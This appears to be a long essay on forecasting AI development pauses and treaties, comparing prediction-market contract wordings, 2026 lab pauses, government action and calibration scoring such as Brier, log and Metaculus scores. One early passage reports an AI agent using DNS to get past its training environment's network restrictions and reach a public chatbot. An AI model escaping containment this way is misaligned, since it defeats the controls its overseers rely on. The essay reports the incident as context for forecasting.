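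Nolan points out that OpenAI had already pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it could build better controls. A forecaster could therefore have estimated separately when a model would reach that level and how likely OpenAI was to keep its pledge. That would probably have worked better than counting half-years since 2023, because AI was quickly getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and anyone could track its progress.

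The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 20 an AI agent had used DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, to get around the network restrictions in its training environment and reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. ChatGPT kept running, and OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened.

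A short contract on a pause could resolve differently depending on whether it uses the date the pause began or the date it was announced. OpenAI announced its September pause on September 25, five days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) places the first pause in July, after the breach, although OpenAI announced it in August. A question with a deadline of July 31 could therefore have resolved either way.

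Here is how the events of 2026 would fare under the two main wordings, ignoring the earlier deadline of the Metaculus question.

| Event | Metaculus: all runs above a certain size | Kalshi: any research, training or development |
|---|---|---|
| June: US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No | No |
| July: OpenAI deactivates a research prototype | No | Arguably |
| August: OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Probably not | Yes |
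| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Probably | Yes |
| October and November: labs pause cryptography research | No | Yes, if national security counts as safety |

The September pause is only a probable Yes because OpenAI defined it by capability, while the Metaculus wording refers to size. The most capable models usually have the largest training runs, so an administrator would most likely accept it. The August pause is harder to classify. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described it as a pause of "frontier training efforts", which suggests Yes, but halting some reinforcement learning leaves other large runs going.

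Neither pause met the standard in the 2023 letter. Both were public, but OpenAI acted alone, outsiders could not verify the halts, and both ended within weeks. On September 11, between the two pauses, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. A coordinated pause would have been closer to what the letter asked for, but Siddiqui noted that the competitors might struggle to agree, and OpenAI paused alone again in September.

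### Whether the contracts paid out

It's unclear whether Kalshi has settled its contract. Under the full terms, the contract should have paid Yes in August, because OpenAI is one of the four companies, its announcements are an accepted source, and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), it said the pause was meant to ensure the technology's safety. The contract closes early once the event happens, so a trader who had bought Yes at 13 cents in June would then have made 87 cents in about two months.

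A No would be hard to defend, though there are two possible arguments against paying in August. One is that the short version of the rules names only the New York Times. But by December 3 the Times had also reported the cryptography pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, so even a strict reading should have been met before the 2027 deadline. The other is that OpenAI may have had mixed motives. Siddiqui reported in September that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. But that was several weeks after the August announcement, and Kalshi's terms don't require safety to be the only reason.

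Polymarket's contract is harder to judge. On October 10 the platform advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure. With three weeks left, 40% works out to about 16% a week. Kalshi's price in June implied about 0.5% a week, even though its contract covered four companies and any kind of research.

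Traders had good reason to raise their estimates after two pauses at OpenAI, but a 16% chance per week of a pause at Anthropic was high. OpenAI had paused at roughly that rate, twice in about three months, during the worst stretch in its history. A trader who accepted 16% would have to think Anthropic was as likely to pause as OpenAI had been then.

北京商报 reported in late September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. If that's correct, Anthropic had partly paused before Polymarket advertised its price. The contract's outcome would then depend on whether its rules counted a partial pause, or one that had already begun.

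It's also unclear how this contract resolved. A general halt at Anthropic would have been major news, and the December reports by Reuters and VandeHei cover only its cryptography work, so No seems more likely. If the contract's terms were as loose as Kalshi's, the cryptography pause that reportedly began at Anthropic in October could have produced a Yes, but nobody reported that pause until more than a month after the contract's deadline.

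The base rate since 2023 is already out of date for new questions about company pauses. Both of OpenAI's pauses began in the seventh half-year after the letter, so Laplace's rule gives only a (1 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 22% chance of another in any later half-year. But OpenAI has said it expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon, and its monitoring now catches an escape within minutes, so the chance of another short pause at OpenAI within a year is probably well above 50%. There has still never been a six-month pause or a joint pause by several labs.

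### Whether a government order has become more likely

If the Hugging Face breach was a "risk awareness moment" in Guest's sense, it affected the companies much faster than it affected their governments. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leaders of the labs that were asked to stop in 2023 now want government help with slowing down.

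But the statement asks for less than the 2023 letter did. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace development deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

The signers argue that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. They want a neutral way to verify that everyone has slowed. An international moratorium would need the same means of verification, which governments would take years to build. The statement is therefore better evidence for a moratorium in the 2030s than for a halt before 2028.

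In November Amodei proposed something closer to an enforceable pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but if the law required approval above a size threshold, it would probably satisfy the terms of the "moratorium" market that Manifold resolved No in 2025.

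According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. It's a fair worry, since large companies can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than smaller competitors. For a forecaster, though, Sacks' position matters more than the merits of the argument, because Trump would have to sign the law or Congress would have to override a veto. Trump said in September that the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes".

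The Trump administration has restricted Anthropic's models, delayed OpenAI's and reportedly asked three companies to stop a line of research, so its objections to regulation are weaker evidence that it would oppose a pause than they seem. Still, Trump's desire to stay ahead of China could explain both the objections and the interventions. Keeping powerful models and code-breaking methods away from foreigners protects the American lead, while halting American training would shrink it.

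Even the cryptography pause has drawn this criticism. One of Reuters' sources complained that it had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Both objections would be stronger against a halt in frontier training. More restrictions on access therefore seem quite likely under this administration, but an order to stop training does not.

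It helps to forecast separately whether the US government will gain the legal power to block training runs and whether it will use that power. Suppose someone gives a 15% chance that Congress will grant the power by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance that, if it does, officials will block a frontier run by that date. The chance of both is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. Adding 2% for an order under existing emergency powers, perhaps after an accident, gives about 5%. If support from the labs' leaders doubled the chance of a law to 30%, the total would rise to 8%. If White House opposition cut the chance of a law to 5%, the total would fall to 3%.

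These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the argument between Amodei and Sacks should move a forecast of an actual halt by only a few percentage points, and a forecast of a law by much more. A platform that asked about the law and the order separately would also get an answer about the law sooner.

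## Measuring calibration when almost every question resolves No

Most of the questions on AI treaties, joint commitments and pauses that have reached their deadlines resolved No. Someone who knew nothing about AI policy could have answered 1% every time and scored very well. On each question that resolved No, a 1% forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.01² = 0.0001, and a 5% forecast 0.0025. Averaged over those questions and rounded to two decimal places, both forecasters' scores would be 0.00, which is a perfect score.

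The difference between these forecasters matters only when an event happens. The table also gives the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast | Brier score on a No | Brier score on a Yes | Log score on a No | Log score on a Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
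| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | −0.051 | −3.00 |

The 1% forecaster's Brier score is worse than the 5% forecaster's by 0.0776 on a Yes and better by 0.0024 on each No, so about 32 Nos make up for one Yes. With the log score it takes 39. Answering 1% therefore beats answering 5% only if fewer than 3% of the events happen under the Brier score, or fewer than 2.5% under the log score.

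The Brier score barely distinguishes between two very low forecasts. If a treaty is agreed, someone who gave it 0.1% has a Brier score only 0.018 worse than someone who gave it 1%, but a log score 2.3 worse. Metaculus wants to forecast important but unlikely events, so it prefers log scores. Tetlock and colleagues recommend them for forecasts of catastrophes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, in a tournament the institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI systems performing at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Under the log score, the superforecasters would need about 20 similar questions to resolve No to catch up with the experts.

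Scores on treaty questions also can't be compared with scores on other topics. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. Answering 30% to all of them would give an average Brier score of 0.21. On a set of treaty questions where 3% resolve Yes, answering 3% every time would give 0.03. The second score looks seven times better, although neither forecaster has shown any ability to tell which questions are more likely to resolve Yes.

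### Baseline and peer scores

Metaculus publishes two scores based on the log score. The baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip:

baseline = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100. If the question resolves No, a 1% forecast earns 98.6 points and a 5% forecast earns 92.6. If it resolves Yes, the 1% forecast loses 564 points and the 5% forecast loses 332.

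The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's:

peer = 100 × (ln p − ln G)

G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the outcome. The participants' peer scores on any one question add up to zero. The community prediction usually has a positive peer score, because a crowd's median is more accurate than most of its members.

Metaculus gave the community prediction a baseline score of 98.2 for the 2025 deadline on its question about whether the United States and China would be party to an AI treaty. The median baseline score for yes-or-no questions across all topics was 17 as of November 2023. But the community prediction's peer score was 1.0. These scores imply typical probabilities of about 1.2% for the community prediction and about 2.2% for the other forecasts. Almost everyone expected no treaty, so the high baseline score reflects an easy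 question and is weak evidence of anyone's skill. That part of the question was also open for less than ten months, so it wasn't a long-range forecast.

The question of whether China would affirm human control of nuclear weapons is more informative. The community prediction closed at 1%, but its baseline score of 80.1 implies a typical forecast of about 13%.

That figure is an average, so a crowd that stayed at 50% for the first five months and at 1% for the remaining 21 would have scored the same. Metaculus also scores the time before a first forecast as zero. If forecasting began a month after the question opened, the typical forecast was nearer 11%.

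The peer score for China was 16.3, which implies that individual forecasts averaged about 26%, twice the community prediction. For Russia, the peer score of 19.9 implies about 28%. Some of this gap probably comes from forecasts that were never updated. A forecast stands until its author changes it, so someone who entered 30% in 2021 and never came back would have lowered the average score, while that forecast counted for less and less in the community prediction.

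By the last week of 2023, a forecaster could put China at 1% almost entirely because so little time was left. The 2021 forecasts therefore have to be scored on their own to tell whether they were reasonable.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose twenty independent questions each have a chance q of resolving Yes. The chance that all twenty resolve No is (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 13.9%. So after twenty Nos, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, and forecasts of 1%, 5% and 12% would all be consistent with that record. At the same confidence level, ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 questions that all resolve No, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

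Comparing two specific forecasts is somewhat easier. Each No is 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 times as likely if the true rate is 1% as if it is 5%. A forecaster needs 73 Nos in a row to favor 1% by 20 to 1, because 1.042⁷³ ≈ 20.

That calculation assumes that all 73 questions resolve No, which has only a 48% chance of happening even if the true rate is 1%. A single Yes is five times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 1%, so it cancels the evidence from 39 Nos. Allowing for the occasional Yes, it takes about 120 questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1.

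Large errors can be detected with far fewer questions. Ten independent questions that all resolve No favor a rate of 12% over one of 36% by more than 20 to 1. A record of a few dozen questions could therefore expose forecasters who badly exaggerate the chance of agreements, but it couldn't settle whether a treaty's probability is 1% or 5%.

### Linked outcomes

These figures all assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the United States and China are not. Suppose relations between the two have an 80% chance of staying bad and a 20% chance of improving. Each of twenty questions has a 1% chance of resolving Yes if relations stay bad and a 21% chance if they improve, which averages to 5%.

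Twenty independent questions, each with a 5% chance of resolving Yes, would all resolve No 36% of the time. The linked questions all resolve No 66% of the time, because one bad diplomatic relationship can make every one of them resolve No. Twenty independent Nos favor a rate of 1% over an average of 5% by 2.3 to 1. Twenty linked Nos favor it by only 1.25 to 1, which is about as much evidence as five independent Nos would provide.

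Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. Even with a thousand, the ratio would still be 1.25 to 1, because each additional No is only more evidence that relations were bad.

Some questions are linked even more tightly. Metaculus asks about the same treaty with deadlines of 2030, 2035 and 2040, so a signature in 2029 would resolve all three Yes. Forecasts on unrelated topics can share errors too. Charles Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, expected the pandemic to have affected many forecasts made in 2015, whatever their topic.

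### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Open Philanthropy, a US funder, reviewed older long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score. The best evidence on political forecasts over decades is still the study Tetlock and colleagues published in 2024. In 1988 and 1997 they asked about nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they added 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

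Forecasters counted as nuclear specialists if they had worked on the subject professionally, as 4 of the 13 had in 1988 and 11 of the 34 had in 1997. Nine of the 34 were specialists on borders. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One rule gives every event a probability of 0%, and the other uses the rate at which such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

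| Topic and years ahead | Share that happened | Always 0% | Actual rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

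Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat both rules, the nuclear specialists by a wide margin. For the 25-year period, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't.

The five-year nuclear row is the closest to AI treaties, because only one of its 42 questions resolved Yes. On those questions, the specialists tied with a rule that always answers 0%, and the others did slightly worse. The same specialists did very well over longer periods, so a forecaster who can't beat that rule when events are this rare may still be very good.

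Calibration explained almost none of the specialists' advantage. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into calibration and refinement, and lower is better for both. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.002 for calibration and 0.032 for refinement, while the others scored 0.003 and 0.054. A forecaster who gave every country the same accurate base rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help a diplomat decide which country to worry about.

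The forecasters had only about a minute per country, so more careful work might have produced better results. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects so that skill had a chance to show, and they acknowledge that skeptics can attribute the results to easy questions and a calm period. Governments can suddenly decide to negotiate an AI treaty, so the border results are probably as relevant here as the nuclear ones.

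### Evidence from forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms have collected far more predictions than Tetlock and colleagues did, but few of those predictions look many years ahead. Dillon analyzed about 47,500 predictions from PredictionBook, a hobbyist site that opened in 2008, including 1,369 made more than five years before their outcomes. Those 1,369 had a better average Brier score (0.140) than predictions made less than a year ahead (0.162).

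People made more low forecasts on the long-range questions, and events happened less often than people expected, which favors low forecasts. People hadn't become better at predicting the distant future, and their calibration got worse with distance. A line Dillon fitted to the forecasts made more than five years ahead would turn a 30% forecast into about 15%, although Dillon advises against using it as a correction.

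Dillon found the same pattern in 798 Metaculus questions. Community predictions were very well calibrated within a year of the outcome and increasingly too high further out. Le found that long-dated market prices on unlikely events are also too high. But in March 2023 Metaculus had only eight questions with forecasts made five years ahead, according to *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*.

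A newer study suggests that the type of question also matters. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, hand-sorted all yes-or-no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. They compared 775 questions that resolve on a set date, such as those about elections, with 798 that can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. Questions on treaties and pauses are of the second kind, while a question on who will sign a declaration at a scheduled summit has a set date.

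When forecasters said 25%, events with a set date happened 23.2% of the time and open-ended events only 17.1%. The difference persisted when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts by the same 202 people and adjusted for topic.

Their explanation is impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, but those who said No must wait until the deadline. Someone who values early points more will therefore lean toward Yes. Suppose a forecaster honestly believes there is a probability e that an event will happen, including a probability s that it happens early, and values early points 1 + r times as much as late ones. With the Brier score, the forecast that serves this person best is

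(e + sr)/(1 + sr)

If an event has a 10% chance of happening (e), including a 5% chance of happening early (s), and early points are worth twice as much as later ones (r = 1), the best forecast is 14.3% rather than 10%. Metaculus scores the time after an early resolution as zero, but this removes the incentive to forecast too high only if forecasters don't care when they receive their points.

A bias toward overrating the chance of dramatic events could produce the same pattern. Hoga and Lehmann point to a small set of questions asking whether something will *not* happen, on which forecasts were too low. Either impatience or overrating dramatic events would explain those low forecasts, so they don't seem to show which is responsible.

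The effect on treaty forecasts is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Hoga and Lehmann's fitted lines adjust a 50% forecast to 48% for an event with a set date and 43% for an open-ended one. They adjust a 10% forecast to almost the same value for both, 5.6% and 5.3%, so low forecasts were apparently too high on both kinds of question. The open-ended line would lower the June 2026 forecast for a US–China treaty before 2030 from 12% to about 7%, and the forecast for an international AI agency from 47% to about 40%.

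These corrections are rough. Hoga and Lehmann fitted the lines to individual forecasts, not to community predictions, and a straight line is unreliable near zero. Half of the forecasts were made less than 118 days ahead, and only 3% of those on open-ended questions concerned AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to be worse over longer periods, but most long-range questions hadn't resolved yet.

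Of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 38 have resolved. Individual experts and superforecasters did no better on these than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The medians of everyone's forecasts were considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that they beat the rule.

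The institute also checked whether the people who did best on the short-range questions held particular views about long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also says it is unclear whether good short-range calibration carries over to distant and loosely defined events. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

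### The resolved questions on AI policy

This table lists the resolved questions on AI agreements and pauses with at least one known forecast. The early figures for China and Russia are estimated from their baseline scores, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Question | Early forecast | Last known forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear review affirms human control, before 2024 | Unknown | 78% | Yes |
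| China affirms human control, before 2024 | About 24% | 1% | No |
| Russia affirms human control, before 2024 | About 23% | 1% | No |
| US and China sign an AI treaty, before 2025 | Unknown | 1% | No |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty, 2025 | About 1% on average | Unknown | No |
| US–China AI treaty, if the US bans TikTok or forces its sale | Unknown | 1% | No |
| US–China talks on nuclear risk, in 2025 | Unknown | 35% | Apparently No |
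| Britain invites China to the Bletchley summit | Unknown | 81% | Yes |
| China declines to attend | Unknown | 2% | No |
| OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic announces a halt to large training runs, before 2026 | 12% | 4% | No |

The nine last known forecasts add up to 2.04 expected Yes outcomes, and two events happened. One or three would also have been unremarkable, so the close match is only weak evidence of good calibration. The two events that happened had the two highest forecasts, which would occur by chance only 1 time in 36. This is decent evidence that forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones shortly before the deadline.

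These ten rows provide almost no evidence about long-range forecasts, because none has a published figure known to come from more than a year before the deadline. Three of them resolved No because the United States and China didn't sign an AI treaty, and the two Bletchley rows describe one invitation and the reply to it, so the ten rows contain at most seven separate outcomes. Three other questions resolved No without any known forecast: whether other nuclear powers would affirm human control, whether the Bletchley summit would produce concrete commitments, and whether the United States would legally restrict large training runs.

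China affirmed human control less than a year after that question's deadline, and OpenAI's September 2026 pause probably met the terms of the last question about nine months late. Both questions resolved No, so a yes-or-no score counts them the same as questions about events that never happen.

The table leaves out Kalshi's contract on company pauses, which runs to the end of 2026, even though OpenAI's pauses appear to have met its terms. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, explains why such questions shouldn't be scored before their deadlines. A question can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve No only at its deadline. Scoring the questions that have resolved so far therefore overstates the share of Yes outcomes.

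In Lehmann's data, only 35 of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the measured frequency of events by 1.5 percentage points. That would be a serious error for forecasts of 1% to 5%. Counting only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids it. Forecasters can also give a separate probability for each year, so that part of a forecast for 2035 can be scored in 2027. Scoring each year separately would give some credit to people who were right about China but a year early.

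Scoring forecasts at fixed dates would avoid relying on the misleading closing figures. Metaculus already calculates "spot" scores, which use only the forecast at one moment, normally when the site first reveals the community prediction. On the China question, a starting forecast of 24% would have scored 60 points, while the closing 1% would have scored 98.6. If platforms published such scores for two years, one year and one month before each deadline, readers could compare forecasts made equally far ahead.

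Intermediate questions would supply more outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking accuracy on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months. For a US–China treaty, these could ask whether the AI dialogue meets on schedule, whether both sides name testing bodies and whether they begin negotiating a text. Forecasters would give some of these a 30% or 50% chance, and only about 36 independent questions are needed to tell those two forecasts apart.

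In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, short-range accuracy gave no indication of whose long-range forecasts to trust. Intermediate questions would be more useful if forecasters said beforehand how much each answer would change their estimate for the treaty.

Grouping linked questions shrinks a record but makes it a more accurate measure of the independent evidence. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. A simpler method is to average the scores within each group and then across groups, so that the three treaty rows in the table count once. That leaves seven outcomes from about four years of forecasting, only five of which are Nos. At this pace, it would take nearly 60 years to collect the 73 Nos that could distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, unless platforms ask many more questions about agreements that don't depend on the US and China.
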